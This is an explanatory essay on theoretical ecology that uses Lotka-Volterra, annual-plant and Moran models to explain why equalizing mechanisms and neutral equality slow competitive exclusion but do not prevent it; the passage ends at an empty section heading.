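# Neutral theory and equalizing mechanisms: why near equality delays competitive exclusion but does not prevent it

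## Competitive exclusion and the two kinds of mechanism that oppose it

Competitive exclusion is the loss of a species from a community because a competitor replaces it. It happens when two species live in the same place and need the same resources, and one turns them into offspring slightly better than the other. Ecologists have had the idea in some form since the early twentieth century, and much of the theory of species diversity concerns why exclusion does not happen more often.

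Two kinds of mechanism help the weaker competitor, and they are easy to confuse. Equalizing mechanisms narrow the gap in competitive ability, which can only postpone exclusion. Stabilizing mechanisms can prevent it by making each species limit itself more than it limits its competitors, so that a species does better when it is rare. Neutral theory, which the ecologist Stephen Hubbell set out in a 2001 book, takes equalizing to its limit. It treats all individuals as equal, whatever their species, and explains diversity by a balance between slow extinction and the arrival of new species.

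### The exclusion principle

*The Competitive Exclusion Principle* (Hardin, 1960) states the principle as "Complete competitors cannot coexist." It concerns two populations that do not interbreed, make their living in the same way and occupy the same territory. If one multiplies even slightly faster than the other, it will eventually displace the other completely. Hardin called this the weak form of the principle because of the "if". The strong form drops the "if", on the ground that no two real processes ever run at exactly the same rate. In Hardin's view, one population therefore always has an advantage, and even the smallest advantage is enough to exclude the other.

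He illustrated this with an imaginary savings bank that has two depositors and pays one 2 percent compound interest and the other 2.01 percent. Whenever their combined funds reach two million dollars, the bank seizes one million, taking from each depositor in proportion to his balance, and then lets both accounts grow again. The ceiling stands for the limited food and shelter of a habitat, and the interest rates stand for the two species' efficiency in producing offspring. The seizures don't change the ratio between the accounts, but the difference in interest does, so the second depositor eventually has all the money. A smaller difference delays this outcome without changing it. If the interest is yearly and the two start with equal sums, the second depositor needs about 7,000 years just to hold twice as much as the first.

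In the classic experiments, described in *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), the Moscow biologist G. F. Gause grew three species of single-celled *Paramecium* in tubes of bacteria and yeast. Each did well alone. *P. caudatum* died out when grown with *P. aurelia* but survived alongside *P. bursaria*, probably because of diet. According to Macmillan's textbook summary, *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?*, *P. caudatum* and *P. aurelia* fed mainly on floating bacteria, while *P. bursaria* fed mainly on yeast cells.

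Many ecologists named the principle after Gause, which Hardin thought unjust. Gause drew no such general conclusion, and he credited the mathematicians Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra with the theory. The American naturalist Joseph Grinnell had already written in 1904 that when two species have nearly the same food habits, "One will crowd out the other."

Hardin acknowledged that observation cannot refute the principle taken by itself. If two apparently identical species coexist, the ecologist concludes that they must differ in some way nobody has noticed yet, and looks for it. Hardin defended this by comparing the principle to Newton's first law, which also can be tested only as part of a larger model. That seems a fair defence, but it means that coexistence is not evidence for or against the principle until someone has measured how the species differ and how they respond to each other. Exclusion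 itself can also be hard to predict. Over more than a decade, Thomas Park and his collaborators kept two species of flour beetle together in closed containers. One species always disappeared, but which one varied even when the experimenters held conditions as constant as they could.

### The puzzle of many similar species

If complete competitors cannot coexist, ecologists need to explain how many similar species live in the same place. *The Paradox of the Plankton* (Hutchinson, 1961) examined what looked like the hardest case, phytoplankton, the drifting microscopic plants and algae of lakes and seas. They live in water with little structure to divide up, and most of them need light, carbon dioxide and much the same minerals. Enrichment experiments had shown that natural waters are strikingly poor in nutrients, at least in summer, so competition should be severe. By the exclusion principle,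 one species should outcompete all the rest. Yet dozens of species share a single lake that has only a handful of limiting nutrients, as *Resolving conceptual issues in Modern Coexistence Theory* (Johnson and Hastings, 2022) notes in restating the problem.

Land plants raise the same difficulty. Some tropical forests hold hundreds of tree species in one hectare, and some grasslands hold dozens of herb species in a square metre (Broekman 2019). Simha (2022) questions whether ecologists should respond by looking for whatever opposes exclusion, and argues that a century of work framed by the exclusion principle has biased ecology towards competition. On this view, researchers in effect ask why species do not coexist, and are then surprised by the diversity they see. The argument has some merit as a point about research priorities, but ecologists still need to explain what happens to two species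 that do compete, which requires a few terms.

### Niche, overlap, fitness and growth when rare

A species' niche is its way of life, including which seeds it eats, where and when it feeds, and what preys on it. Niche overlap is the extent to which two species depend on, and run short of, the same things. Two kinds of finch that live year-round in the same hedgerows overlap completely if they eat exactly the same seeds and nothing else separates them, but only partially if one eats mostly thistle seed and the other mostly sunflower.

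Species can also differ in fitness, which here means the average competitive ability of a whole species relative to others with a similar way of life. One finch may do better in the hedgerow because it finds seeds faster or needs fewer of them to stay alive. When nothing favours the rarer competitor, the fitter species wins. Two finches with similar fitness can eat quite different seeds, and two that eat identical seeds can be far apart in fitness. Confusing these two kinds of similarity is the most common mistake on this subject. Peter Chesson, whose theory most ecologists now use, told Hari Sridhar in an interview that he wrote his best-known paper partly because so few people seemed to see the difference.

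The last term is growth rate when rare, also called invasion growth rate. If a dozen of the weaker finches enter hedgerows that the stronger finch has already filled, this rate is positive when the newcomers leave more than enough offspring per head to replace themselves, and negative when they leave too few. Schreiber (2022), in *Does deterministic coexistence theory matter in a finite world*, defines it as a species' per-head growth at vanishingly low density while its competitors are at equilibrium. The paper gives the standard rule that two species coexist when both have a positive long-term growth rate when rare. The reasoning is that every species eventually has bad years, and one that cannot recover from low numbers will eventually die out.

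### Equalizing and stabilizing

Peter Chesson (2000), in *Mechanisms of maintenance of species diversity*, used growth from low density to classify the many explanations for coexistence. He argued that mechanisms work in two major ways. They are equalizing to the extent that they reduce average fitness differences between species, and stabilizing to the extent that they increase the harm members of a species do to each other relative to the harm they do to other species.

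The finches that prefer different seeds show how stabilization works. When the thistle-eater is abundant, thistle seed runs short, which hurts other thistle-eaters most. When it is rare, the few remaining birds have plenty of thistle seed. Each species limits itself more than it limits the other, which gives the rare one an advantage that it loses as it becomes common. Predators can have the same effect if they concentrate on whichever prey is common. Equalizing does not depend on how common each species is. A parasite that weakens the stronger finch by a fixed amount narrows the gap just as much when the weaker finch is common as when it is nearly gone.

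Chesson wrote that stabilizing mechanisms are essential for stable coexistence. Equalizing mechanisms may make coexistence possible when stabilizing mechanisms are present, but without them they "can, at best, slow competitive exclusion" (quoted in Norris-Tull, 2020, *How ecosystems maintain diversity*).

"Equalizing" and "stabilizing" describe effects, and one mechanism can have both. Chesson told Sridhar that readers often miss this, and that he had not expected the dichotomy to take on such a life of its own. For example, a predator that kills more of the dominant species has an equalizing effect, because that species then needs more food to maintain its numbers, which lowers its fitness towards that of its rivals. If the predator also multiplies when the dominant species is common, and then kills more of that species, the resulting feedback can be stabilizing.

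### The condition for two species

The argument is easier to check in symbols. The usual starting point is the Lotka–Volterra model, in which each species' growth falls in a straight line as either species becomes more abundant:

per-head growth of species 1 = r₁(1 − α₁₁N₁ − α₁₂N₂)

Here N₁ and N₂ are the densities of the two species, and r₁ is the growth rate of species 1 in an empty habitat. The coefficient α₁₁ measures how strongly each member of species 1 slows the growth of its own species, and α₁₂ measures how strongly each member of species 2 slows the growth of species 1. The equation for species 2 is the same with the labels swapped.

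On its own, species 2 stops growing at a density of 1/α₂₂. If individuals of species 1 are then introduced in numbers too small to have a noticeable effect, their growth rate when rare is r₁(1 − α₁₂/α₂₂). This rate is positive only if α₁₂ is smaller than α₂₂, meaning that members of species 2 limit their own species' growth more than they limit that of species 1.

Chesson, in *Ecological Niches and Diversity Maintenance*, connects these coefficients to overlap and fitness through an older model by Robert MacArthur, in which consumers eat resources that regrow. Niche overlap, ρ, runs from 0 (no shared resources) to 1 (complete overlap). The fitness of a species, κ, is the most food it could harvest with every resource at full stock, less the food it needs to break even, divided by how sensitive its growth is to changes in supply. In this model α₁₂/α₂₂ equals ρκ₂/κ₁, so

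growth rate when rare of species 1 = r₁(1 − ρκ₂/κ₁)

A fitter competitor thus does harm only in proportion to the overlap. With ρ = 2/3, species 2 must be more than one and a half times as fit as species 1 to exclude it. Requiring that both species grow when rare gives the condition for stable coexistence:

ρ < κ₁/κ₂ < 1/ρ

| Niche overlap ρ | Fitness ratios κ₁/κ₂ that allow stable coexistence |
|---|---|
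| 0.33 | 0.33 to 3 |
| 0.67 | 0.67 to 1.5 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 to 1.11 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 to 1.01 |
| 1 | none |

The range of κ₁/κ₂ that allows stable coexistence narrows as overlap rises and disappears at ρ = 1, where the condition becomes 1 < κ₁/κ₂ < 1. No ratio satisfies this, not even exactly 1. When the species are perfectly equal and overlap completely, each one's growth rate when rare is zero, so a species that is almost extinct tends neither to decline further nor to recover. The two populations settle somewhere on the line α₁₁N₁ + α₂₂N₂ = 1 and stay there until a disturbance shifts them, after which they settle at a new point on the line.

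A little algebra shows what each kind of mechanism contributes. The bracket in the growth rate when rare, 1 − ρκ₂/κ₁, is the sum of two parts:

(κ₁ − κ₂)/κ₁ + (1 − ρ)κ₂/κ₁

The first part compares fitnesses and is negative for the weaker species. The second is the stabilizing part, positive whenever overlap is incomplete and zero when ρ = 1. (The fitness ratio turns up in the second part as well, an early sign of the later objection that the two kinds of mechanism are entangled.)

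Suppose species 2 is 1.8 times as fit as species 1 and ρ is 2/3. The fitness part is −0.8 and the stabilizing part is +0.6, so species 1 declines when rare, at 0.2 times r₁. If a disease of the stronger species reduces the ratio to 1.3, the parts become −0.3 and about +0.43. Their sum is now positive, so species 1 can recover from rarity even though the stabilizing part is smaller than before. Chesson counts equalizing as a contributor to stable coexistence because large fitness inequalities can outweigh stabilization that would otherwise be enough. Reducing overlap would also have let species 1 recover, since at a ratio of 1.8 any ρ below about 0.56 is sufficient.

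If the same disease affects two species with complete overlap, the sum rises from −0.8 to −0.3, so species 1 declines more slowly but still declines. Closing the gap further raises the sum to −0.1, then to −0.01, and finally to zero when the gap is gone, but cannot make it positive.

Barabás, D'Andrea and Stump (2018) point out in *Chesson's coexistence theory* that most people who write about stabilization and equalization cite the 2000 paper, though Chesson revised the concepts in 2003, when he redefined stabilization as a property of whole communities rather than single species. They also object to some of the conclusions ecologists have drawn from the theory. One is that Chesson proved that arbitrarily similar species can coexist stably, which they list among the claims that the theory either fails to support or supports only with great care in the interpretation. The inequality does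 allow stable coexistence over some range of fitness ratios at every overlap below 1, but it allows none when ρ = 1.

### Stable and unstable coexistence

Coexistence can be stable or unstable. In stable coexistence, each species tends to recover after falling to low numbers. Populations can still fluctuate widely, as in Chesson's simulated example of two species in a varying environment, where each recovers whenever it becomes scarce. In what he calls unstable coexistence, species live side by side for a time, perhaps a very long time, but nothing restores a species that has become rare, and diversity slowly declines. Chesson observed that models of unstable coexistence had dealt almost exclusively with equalizing mechanisms. He thought they would be more robust with some stabilization added, even too little to make the whole system stable.

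A census cannot distinguish very slow exclusion from stable coexistence, because a forest losing one tree species every few thousand years looks the same in any given decade as a forest losing none. Making one species rare and watching whether it increases is a better test. *Is Hutchinson's zombie idea about coexistence not a zombie after all?!*, a post on the blog of the journal Oikos, points out that this test guards against mistaking slow exclusion for coexistence.

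Johnson and Hastings warn that passing this test, by having a positive growth rate when rare, is neither necessary nor sufficient for coexistence. Some species do badly at low numbers for reasons unrelated to competition, such as difficulty finding mates, yet persist once established. Some newcomers increase at first but later lose to the residents. The calculation also assumes populations so large that chance cannot eliminate the last few individuals, an assumption no real population meets. Carmel (2017) concludes that over realistic timescales, whether two species persist indefinitely may be the wrong question. Competitors can persist together for very long periods even when theory predicts eventual exclusion, and chance or disturbance means that even stable pairs do not last forever, so the rate of exclusion is arguably more relevant.

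## How a narrower fitness gap slows exclusion

In Hardin's savings bank analogy, the ratio between the two accounts changed only because their interest rates differed. We can use the same reasoning to calculate how long a weaker competitor will persist.

### A constant gap

Suppose two species overlap completely, and crowding lowers the growth of every individual by the same amount, C, whatever its species. C may rise and fall as the habitat fills and empties. Then

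per-head growth of species 1 = r₁ − C

per-head growth of species 2 = r₂ − C

A population's per-head growth rate is also the rate at which its natural logarithm changes. Subtracting the second line from the first therefore gives the rate of change of the log of the ratio N₁/N₂, and C cancels. If species 2 is the stronger and s stands for the gap r₂ − r₁, then

ln(N₁/N₂) at time t = ln(N₁/N₂) at the start − st

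How C depends on the two populations makes no difference. Mallmin, Traulsen and De Monte (2025) show in *Fluctuating growth rates link turnover and unevenness in species-rich communities* that the crowding term cancels for any number of species, provided it is the same for all of them. In the Lotka–Volterra model of the previous section, r₁(κ₂ − κ₁)/κ₁ replaces s. This is the rate at which a weaker species with complete overlap declines once it is rare.

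The ratio falls a thousandfold when st reaches ln 1000, or about 6.9, so halving the gap s doubles the time t required. The fall takes about 345 years with a gap of 2 percent a year, 690 years with 1 percent, and 6,900 years with 0.1 percent.

A larger population delays exclusion much less than a narrower fitness gap does. If two species start with equal numbers in a habitat that holds K individuals, the weaker one falls to one individual after roughly ln(K)/s years, where s is the fitness gap. With a 1 percent gap, that takes about 690 years for a thousand individuals and 1,380 years for a million, so multiplying the population by a thousand adds no more time than halving the gap. A head start also has a limited effect. At this gap, a weaker species that begins with 99 percent of the individuals keeps its majority for about 460 years, then declines as if the two had started with equal numbers.

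For much of that time, the weaker species' share of the total changes little. The share, p, falls at the rate sp(1 − p), which is small when p is close to 1 or 0. With the same 1 percent gap, the share takes about 240 years to fall from 99 to 90 percent, then only about 440 more to fall from 90 to 10 percent.

### A gap that changes

If the gap varies, the log ratio falls by the accumulated gap, which is the area under the curve of s against time:

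ln(N₁/N₂) at time t = ln(N₁/N₂) at the start − ∫ s dt

The fitness gap at any one moment is a poor guide to which species is winning. In a simulation by Mallmin and colleagues, the successful species were hard to identify from their momentary fitness but stood out clearly once fitness was summed from the start.

Narrowing the gap does not reverse the decline that has already happened. A gap of 4 percent a year that lasts 50 years cuts the ratio to about 14 percent of its starting value. If the gap then closes completely, the ratio stays at that level.

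If the fitness gap keeps narrowing, whether exclusion still occurs depends on how fast it narrows. If the gap starts at 10 percent a year and halves every ten years, the accumulated gap never exceeds about 1.44, so the ratio never falls below about 24 percent of its starting value. If the gap instead shrinks to a half of its starting value after ten years, a third after twenty, a quarter after thirty and so on, the accumulated gap grows without limit. The ratio still falls a thousandfold, but this takes about 10,000 years, compared with 69 years if the gap stays constant.

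In theory, equalizing can do more than delay exclusion if the fitness gap shrinks toward zero quickly enough. Even then, equal competitors with complete niche overlap do not recover from setbacks, and chance eventually removes one of them.

When the gap widens over time, equalizing delays exclusion by far less than the constant-gap formula suggests. Suppose the gap starts at 1 percent a year and doubles every ten years. The thousandfold fall then takes about 56 years. If the gap starts at 0.5 percent instead and doubles at the same pace, the fall takes about 66 years. In general, halving a gap that grows exponentially delays the fall by less than one doubling time of the gap.

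The gap can also change sign, as when wet years favour one plant and dry years the other. If wet and dry years alternate with perfect regularity, the accumulated gap stays within bounds and neither species takes over. If they alternate irregularly, the accumulated gap wanders like a random walk and tends to move further from zero, even when neither species has the advantage on average. Mallmin and colleagues simulated 100 species with identical average fitness and equal starting numbers, taking a day as roughly one generation. A handful of species dominated within a few hundred days, and a single one after a few thousand. With their settings, two species' accumulated fitnesses typically differ by about 10 after 1,000 days, so one species outnumbers the other by about 20,000 to one.

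When average fitnesses differ, the species with the higher average eventually wins, but a small gap takes time to outweigh the fluctuations. In the same simulated environment, an average gap of 1 percent a day takes about 1,000 days to match the typical effect of the fluctuations. Narrowing the gap much further would not delay exclusion much longer, because by about day 1,000 the fluctuations would already have made one species very rare. Mallmin and colleagues deliberately left out the ways a varying environment can favour rare species, so these results show the effect of fluctuation without any stabilization.

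### Two annual plants

All of this assumes complete overlap. Adler, HilleRisLambers and Levine (2007), in *A niche for neutrality*, use a model of two annual plants in which it is easy to vary the gap and the stabilization separately. The number of plants of species 1 next year is

λ₁N₁ / (1 + α₁₁N₁ + α₁₂N₂)

where λ₁ is its fecundity, the number of offspring per plant when there is no competition, and the α coefficients again measure competition within and between the species. Species 2 follows the same rule.

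If all four coefficients are equal, each species' fecundity is divided by the same number, so the ratio N₁/N₂ is multiplied by λ₁/λ₂ every year. The paper's two examples both have an average fecundity of 10. When the gap is large, with fecundities of 7.2 and 12.8, the multiplier is 0.56 and the ratio falls a thousandfold in about 12 years. When the gap is small, with fecundities of 9.8 and 10.2, the multiplier is 0.96 and the same fall takes about 173 years.

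To add stabilization, Adler and colleagues reduce competition between the species to 0.55 of competition within each. The weaker species' growth factor when rare is then

(λ₁/λ₂) × λ₂ / (1 + (α₁₂/α₂₂)(λ₂ − 1))

This is a yearly multiplier, so the species recovers from rarity if the multiplier is above 1 (the growth rates used earlier had to be above zero). The first part, λ₁/λ₂, measures the fitness difference. The rest measures stabilization and equals 1 when plants of species 2 harm both species equally.

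| Fecundities | Competition between species, relative to within | Fitness part | Stabilizing part | Growth factor when rare | Outcome for the weaker species |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 10.2 | 1 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.96 | Thousandfold fall in 173 years |
| 8.1 and 11.9 | 1 | 0.68 | 1 | 0.68 | Thousandfold fall in 18 years |
| 7.2 and 12.8 | 1 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.56 | Thousandfold fall in 12 years |
| 8.1 and 11.9 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 1.70 | 1.16 | Recovers from rarity |
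| 7.2 and 12.8 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.71 | 0.96 | Declines about 4 percent a year once rare |

The second row is not one of the paper's cases but follows from the same formula. Changing the fecundities from 7.2 and 12.8 to 8.1 and 11.9 is a modest equalizing step. Without stabilization, it lets the weaker species persist six years longer. With competition between species at 0.55, the same step turns the weaker species' decline into a recovery, although the stabilizing part hardly changes. If the two fecundities still add up to 20, the weaker plant recovers once its fecundity passes about 7.4.

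The first and last rows have almost the same growth factor, though one pair is nearly equal with no stabilization and the other is very unequal with considerable stabilization, but not enough to prevent exclusion. Once the weaker species is rare, an ecologist could not tell from its rate of decline alone which pair it belonged to.

Fecundity accounts for the entire fitness difference only in this model. Adler and colleagues point out that other traits, such as the ability to capture space, determine it in other models. They also conclude that large fitness gaps without stabilization cannot be common in diverse communities, because exclusion would be too fast. That leaves open whether real communities combine small gaps with weak stabilization or large gaps with strong stabilization, and they propose field tests to find out.

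### The rate of exclusion

In *Using exclusion rate to unify niche and neutral perspectives on coexistence*, Carmel, Suprunenko and colleagues define the exclusion rate as the inverse of the expected time until one of the competitors is extinct. An expected time of 200 years gives a rate of 0.005 per year, and a pair that coexists indefinitely has a rate of zero.

In their account, niche overlap makes exclusion possible, and the difference in competitive ability determines how quickly it happens. Exclusion is therefore faster when species have similar needs but slower when they have similar competitive abilities.

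The model has two consumers, A and B, that feed on two resources. The resources arrive at a constant rate, and each consumer grows in proportion to what it eats and dies at a fixed rate μ. A consumer's competitive ability is the product of its consumption rates on the two resources, and its preference is the ratio between them. *Competitive similarity* is the weaker consumer's ability divided by the stronger one's. *Niche overlap* is the smaller preference divided by the larger. Both measures run from 0 to 1. This overlap is not Chesson's ρ, whose definition does not fit the model.

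Suppose one finch eats thistle and sunflower seed at rates of 4 and 1, and another eats them at rates of 2 and 2. Both have an ability of 4, so their competitive similarity is 1, but their preferences are 4 and 1, so their overlap is 0.25. A third finch with rates of 1 and 1 overlaps completely with the second but has only a quarter of its ability.

With their simplifying assumptions (fast-renewing resources that arrive equally and disappear only when eaten, and equal death rates), the growth rate when rare of the weaker consumer comes out as

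μ × [√CS × (1 + NO) / (2√NO) − 1]

where CS is competitive similarity and NO is niche overlap. The table gives this rate as a fraction of μ. A negative value means exclusion, and the further below zero it is, the sooner exclusion comes.

| Competitive similarity | Overlap 0.25 | Overlap 0.5 | Overlap 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | +0.22 | +0.03 | −0.03 |
| 0.8 | +0.12 | −0.05 | −0.11 |
| 0.5 | −0.12 | −0.25 | −0.29 |
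| 0.2 | −0.44 | −0.53 | −0.55 |

Overlap largely determines whether exclusion happens among fairly even competitors, but the speed of any exclusion usually depends more on competitive similarity. At a similarity of 0.2, raising the overlap from 0.25 to 1 makes the decline only about a quarter faster. At complete overlap, raising the similarity from 0.2 to 0.95 slows the decline roughly twentyfold. Carmel and colleagues conclude that nearly all cases of slow exclusion will involve species of very similar ability, whatever their overlap, and that ecologists have paid too little attention to competitive ability.

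In *Time to Competitive Exclusion*, Kramer and Drake found a compatible result using a resource model that includes chance. Competitive imbalance was among the most important influences on the time to extinction, along with population size and the weaker species' demographic rates. Carmel and colleagues cite a plant experiment by Dybzinski and Tilman that provides some support. Exclusion took longer when the species were about equally good at extracting nitrogen from the soil than when one was clearly better.

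### Do moderately similar species exclude each other fastest?

Species with similar needs may also have similar competitive abilities, as close relatives might. Carmel and colleagues calculated exclusion rates for 1,000 randomly generated pairs of species in which overlap in needs and competitive similarity were correlated. The rate was highest for moderately similar pairs and close to zero for pairs that were very similar or very different.

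Under the formula above, this depends strongly on how the two kinds of similarity are linked. If competitive similarity always equals overlap, there is no hump. The decline is slowest for near-identical species and gets steadily faster as they diverge, up to half the death rate. If instead competitive similarity rises in a straight line from one half to 1 as overlap goes from 0 to 1, there is a hump. The weaker species declines at 0.024μ at an overlap of 0.9, at 0.081μ at 0.5, and at only 0.012μ at 0.25. At 0.2 it can recover from rarity.

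Carmel and colleagues acknowledge that the rate need not approach zero for very different species unless some trade-off prevents one of them from being far better at consuming both resources.

In a model with many species, very similar species can also coexist for a long time. Fort, Scheffer and van Nes (2010), in *The Clumping Transition in Niche Competition*, placed 200 species along a single niche axis, such as body size, where each competed most strongly with its neighbours. After 1,000 generations, the survivors formed four clumps of similar species, and the species between the clumps had gone extinct. By 10,000 generations, only one species remained in each clump. The clumps persist only if a stabilizing term is added to the model.

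Evidence from living species is less favourable. For *Phylogenetic limiting similarity and competitive exclusion* (2011), Violle, Nemergut and colleagues grew ten species of bacteria-eating protists in all 45 possible pairs, with three cultures of each pair. One species excluded the other in 72 of the 135 cultures. Exclusion was more frequent and faster between closer relatives, with no sign of the slowdown expected from the hump among the most similar species.

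This does not refute the model, because the experimenters did not measure competitive ability. The relatives may have shared a diet without being closely matched in ability, in which case the model also predicts fast exclusion. But the result does count against assuming that related species have near-equal ability as well as similar needs. Carmel and colleagues cite only one empirical study to support the hump, a study of the vertebrates of Borneo. According to Godoy (2014), direct studies of whether relatedness predicts the outcome of competition have had mixed results. The hump is probably best treated as a possibility that depends on how traits are correlated in a given group, and as much less certain than the simpler finding that near-equal ability slows exclusion.

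### Slow exclusion and coexistence over finite times

Because very slow exclusion looks the same as stable coexistence in a census, Carmel and colleagues argue that models of real communities need to include the factors that slow exclusion as well as those that prevent it.

Demographic stochasticity, the chance variation in who dies and who reproduces, further blurs the boundary between coexistence and exclusion. In simulations where the stronger species numbered 2,000, 200 or 20 at equilibrium, exclusion was faster overall in smaller populations. As population size fell, the region of zero exclusion first lost its sharp edge and then disappeared. In the smallest populations, only pairs of species with little niche overlap lasted.

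A pair of species undergoing slow exclusion and a pair that coexists might look the same for a decade and still have very different prospects. Schreiber and co-authors fitted a similar annual-plant model to field measurements on 90 pairs of Californian species and added demographic stochasticity. Pairs that the theory expects to coexist were predicted to do so for more than 1,000 years, even in communities of ten individuals. By the formula at the start of this section, a pair with complete overlap, ten individuals and a fitness gap of 1 percent a year would last about 230 years before exclusion, and chance would shorten that time drastically.

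In the same study, larger fitness differences did not always shorten the predicted coexistence time, because a change in fitness or overlap can also change how many individuals of each species the habitat supports. The species' growth rates when rare explained 60 percent of the variation in coexistence times. Adding their equilibrium population sizes raised that to more than 99 percent.

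## How chance removes one of two equal competitors

In the formulas of the previous section, the ratio between two species stays constant forever if they overlap completely and have no fitness gap. Those formulas leave out demographic stochasticity, the luck of individual births and deaths, which constantly shifts the species' shares a little. Ecologists call this random change ecological drift. With complete overlap, nothing pulls the shares back, so the drift ends only when one species is gone.

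### The Moran model

The statistician Patrick Moran published the standard model of this process in 1958 to describe variants of a gene. Blythe and McKane explain in *Stochastic Models of Evolution in Genetics, Ecology and Linguistics* that the same mathematics describes competing species, with individuals in place of genes and species in place of variants.

The habitat has room for exactly N individuals. Each step of the model has two parts:

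1. One individual, picked at random, produces one offspring of its own species.
2. One individual, also picked at random, dies, and the offspring takes its place.

The same individual may be picked both to reproduce and to die. If n of the N individuals belong to species 1, that species gains a member when the individual that reproduces belongs to it and the one that dies does not, which has probability (n/N)(1 − n/N). It loses a member when the reverse happens, which has the same probability. Otherwise, the number of individuals in each species stays the same. The individuals are neutral, meaning that their species does not affect their chances of reproducing or dying.

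Suppose a hedgerow holds four finches, two of each species. After one step, each species has a one in four chance of leading 3–1, and there is an even chance of no change. From 3–1, the next step leads to 4–0 with probability 3/16 and back to 2–2 with probability 3/16. A 4–0 split is permanent, because no parent is left to produce the missing species. Starting from 2–2, one species is lost after about nine steps on average. Four steps make one generation, in which each individual is replaced once on average, so the two species coexist for an average of a little over two generations.

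Assuming a fixed number of individuals makes little difference to the result. Badali and Zilman (2019), in *Effects of niche overlap on co-existence, fixation and invasion in a population*, added random births and deaths to the Lotka–Volterra model and let the total population vary. With equal species and complete overlap, the total stayed close to the number the habitat supports, while the species' shares drifted randomly along the line of possible mixtures described in the first section. The time until one species disappeared agreed well with the Moran model. With any less overlap, this time grew exponentially with population size.

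### Each species' chance of winning

An equal competitor's chance of taking over the whole habitat (its fixation probability) is the same as its starting share of the individuals. If species 1 begins with 30 percent of the individuals, it has a 30 percent chance of taking over.

At every step, species 1 is as likely to gain a member as to lose one, so its average number over many repetitions stays at its starting number, n. Each repetition ends with species 1 having either N members or none. For the average to equal n, the proportion of repetitions that end with N must be n/N.

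We can also look at ancestry. After enough time, every individual alive descends from one member of the original population. Each of the N original members is equally likely to be that ancestor, and n of them belong to species 1.

A species that arrives as a single individual therefore has one chance in N of replacing an equal competitor, where N is the total number of individuals in the habitat. In a habitat of 1,000, it dies out 999 times out of 1,000, so equality does little to protect a rare species. *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) notes that the one-in-N result is central to Motoo Kimura's neutral theory of molecular evolution.

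### How long it takes

The exclusion time comes from a similar step-by-step argument. Let T(n) be the expected number of steps until one species is gone when species 1 has n members. After one step, the count is n + 1, n − 1 or still n, with the probabilities given above, so T(n) must equal one step plus the average of the expected times from those three positions. Rearranged, this gives

T(n + 1) − 2T(n) + T(n − 1) = −N²/(n(N − n))

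with T(0) = T(N) = 0. For large N the left side is close to a second derivative, and integrating twice gives the time as a function of the starting share x. After division by N to convert steps into generations, the result is

exclusion time = −N[x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x)] generations

From equal shares this equals N ln 2, or about 0.69N.

A rough calculation gives nearly the same answer. In a population of 1,000 split equally between two species, chance typically moves each species' share by about 2.2 percentage points per generation, in either direction. The distance a random walk covers grows with the square root of time, so a share takes about (50/2.2)², or 500, generations to drift 50 points. The true figure is 693 because the movements become smaller as one species becomes rare.

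| Starting shares (N = 1,000) | Rarer species' chance of winning | Expected exclusion time in generations |
|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | 50% | 693 |
| 75:25 | 25% | 562 |
| 90:10 | 10% | 325 |
| 99:1 | 1% | 56 |

A single newcomer lasts only seven or eight generations on average. The rare one that does take over needs about 1,000.

Individual outcomes vary widely around these averages. If two species start with equal shares, the chance that both are still present after t generations is about 1.5e^(−2t/N), according to Blythe and McKane's solution for the later stages of the process. For N = 1,000, half of all pairs have lost a species by about generation 550, but one pair in five lasts beyond generation 1,000. Among the pairs that last this long, every split of the habitat is about equally likely, so 95:5 is about as likely as 50:50.

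Simulations in *Species diversity in a metacommunity with patches connected by periodic coalescence*, a 2019 study of a neutral model, confirm the formula. In 10,000 runs with 128 individuals, the average time was 11,269 steps, against an expected 11,356.5. The study also simulated the Wright–Fisher model, in which the whole population is replaced at once, as in annual plants. The expected time there is 2N ln 2 generations, twice as long, because every individual lives for exactly one generation, whereas in the Moran model lifespans also vary by chance, which adds to the drift.

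In the previous section's example of ten annual plants with a fitness gap of 1 percent a year, exclusion would take about 230 years without chance. With chance, the Wright–Fisher formula gives about 14 years. For a population of a million, the Moran formula gives 693,000 generations. The population size N should count only the individuals that breed, which are often far fewer than a census finds.

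### Adding a fitness gap

Cremer, Reichenbach and Frey (2009), in *The edge of neutral evolution in social dilemmas*, worked out what happens when one type has a constant advantage, using a population in which cooperators' fitness is lower than defectors' by an amount c. The same mathematics applies to two species with complete overlap and a fitness gap of c per generation. Individuals still die at random, but they reproduce in proportion to their fitness.

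In one generation, a 1 percent gap moves equal shares by only a quarter of a percentage point, far less than the 2.2 points that chance typically moves them when N is 1,000. But the gap always pushes in the same direction, so its effect grows in proportion to time, while the effect of chance grows with the square root of time. The gap therefore matters more the longer both species last. Since drift takes about N generations to remove a species, the gap's importance relative to chance depends on the product cN.

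From equal shares, the weaker species' chance of winning simplifies to

P₁ = 1/(1 + e^(cN/2))

and the expected exclusion time is

T = (1/c) × {P₁[Ei(cN/2) − ln(cN) − γ + e^(cN)(Ei(−cN) − Ei(−cN/2))] + P₂[ln(cN) + γ − Ei(−cN/2) + e^(−cN)(Ei(cN/2) − Ei(cN))]}

Here P₂ = 1 − P₁ is the stronger species' chance of winning, γ is about 0.577, and Ei is the exponential integral. The article prints 1/N instead of 1/c at the front of the formula, which must be a misprint. With 1/N, the time would fall to zero as the gap closed, but the article correctly gives N ln 2 for that case.

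| Fitness gap c (N = 1,000) | cN | Weaker species' chance of winning | Expected exclusion time in generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 2 in 10²² | 52 |
| 1% | 10 | 0.7% | 317 |
| 0.25% | 2.5 | 22% | 624 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 38% | 681 |
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 693 |

Cremer and colleagues place the boundary between drift and selection at cN = 2.5. Exclusion time grows in proportion to N below this boundary, as it does for equal competitors, but only with the logarithm of N above it. The transition is gradual for any one pair of species, although they describe it as notably sharp, which is fair for graphs that span several orders of magnitude. At the boundary, exclusion time is 90 percent of its value for equal competitors, but the weaker species wins only 22 percent of the time. A gap can therefore barely change how long two species coexist and still have a large effect on which one survives.

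Chance can also protect the weaker species. If a single individual of a species with a 1 percent advantage arrives in a habitat of 1,000 individuals, its species has only about a 1 percent chance of taking over. That is ten times the chance of a newcomer with no advantage, but drift still eliminates the species about 99 percent of the time, before its advantage has had time to matter.

### Diminishing returns and a ceiling

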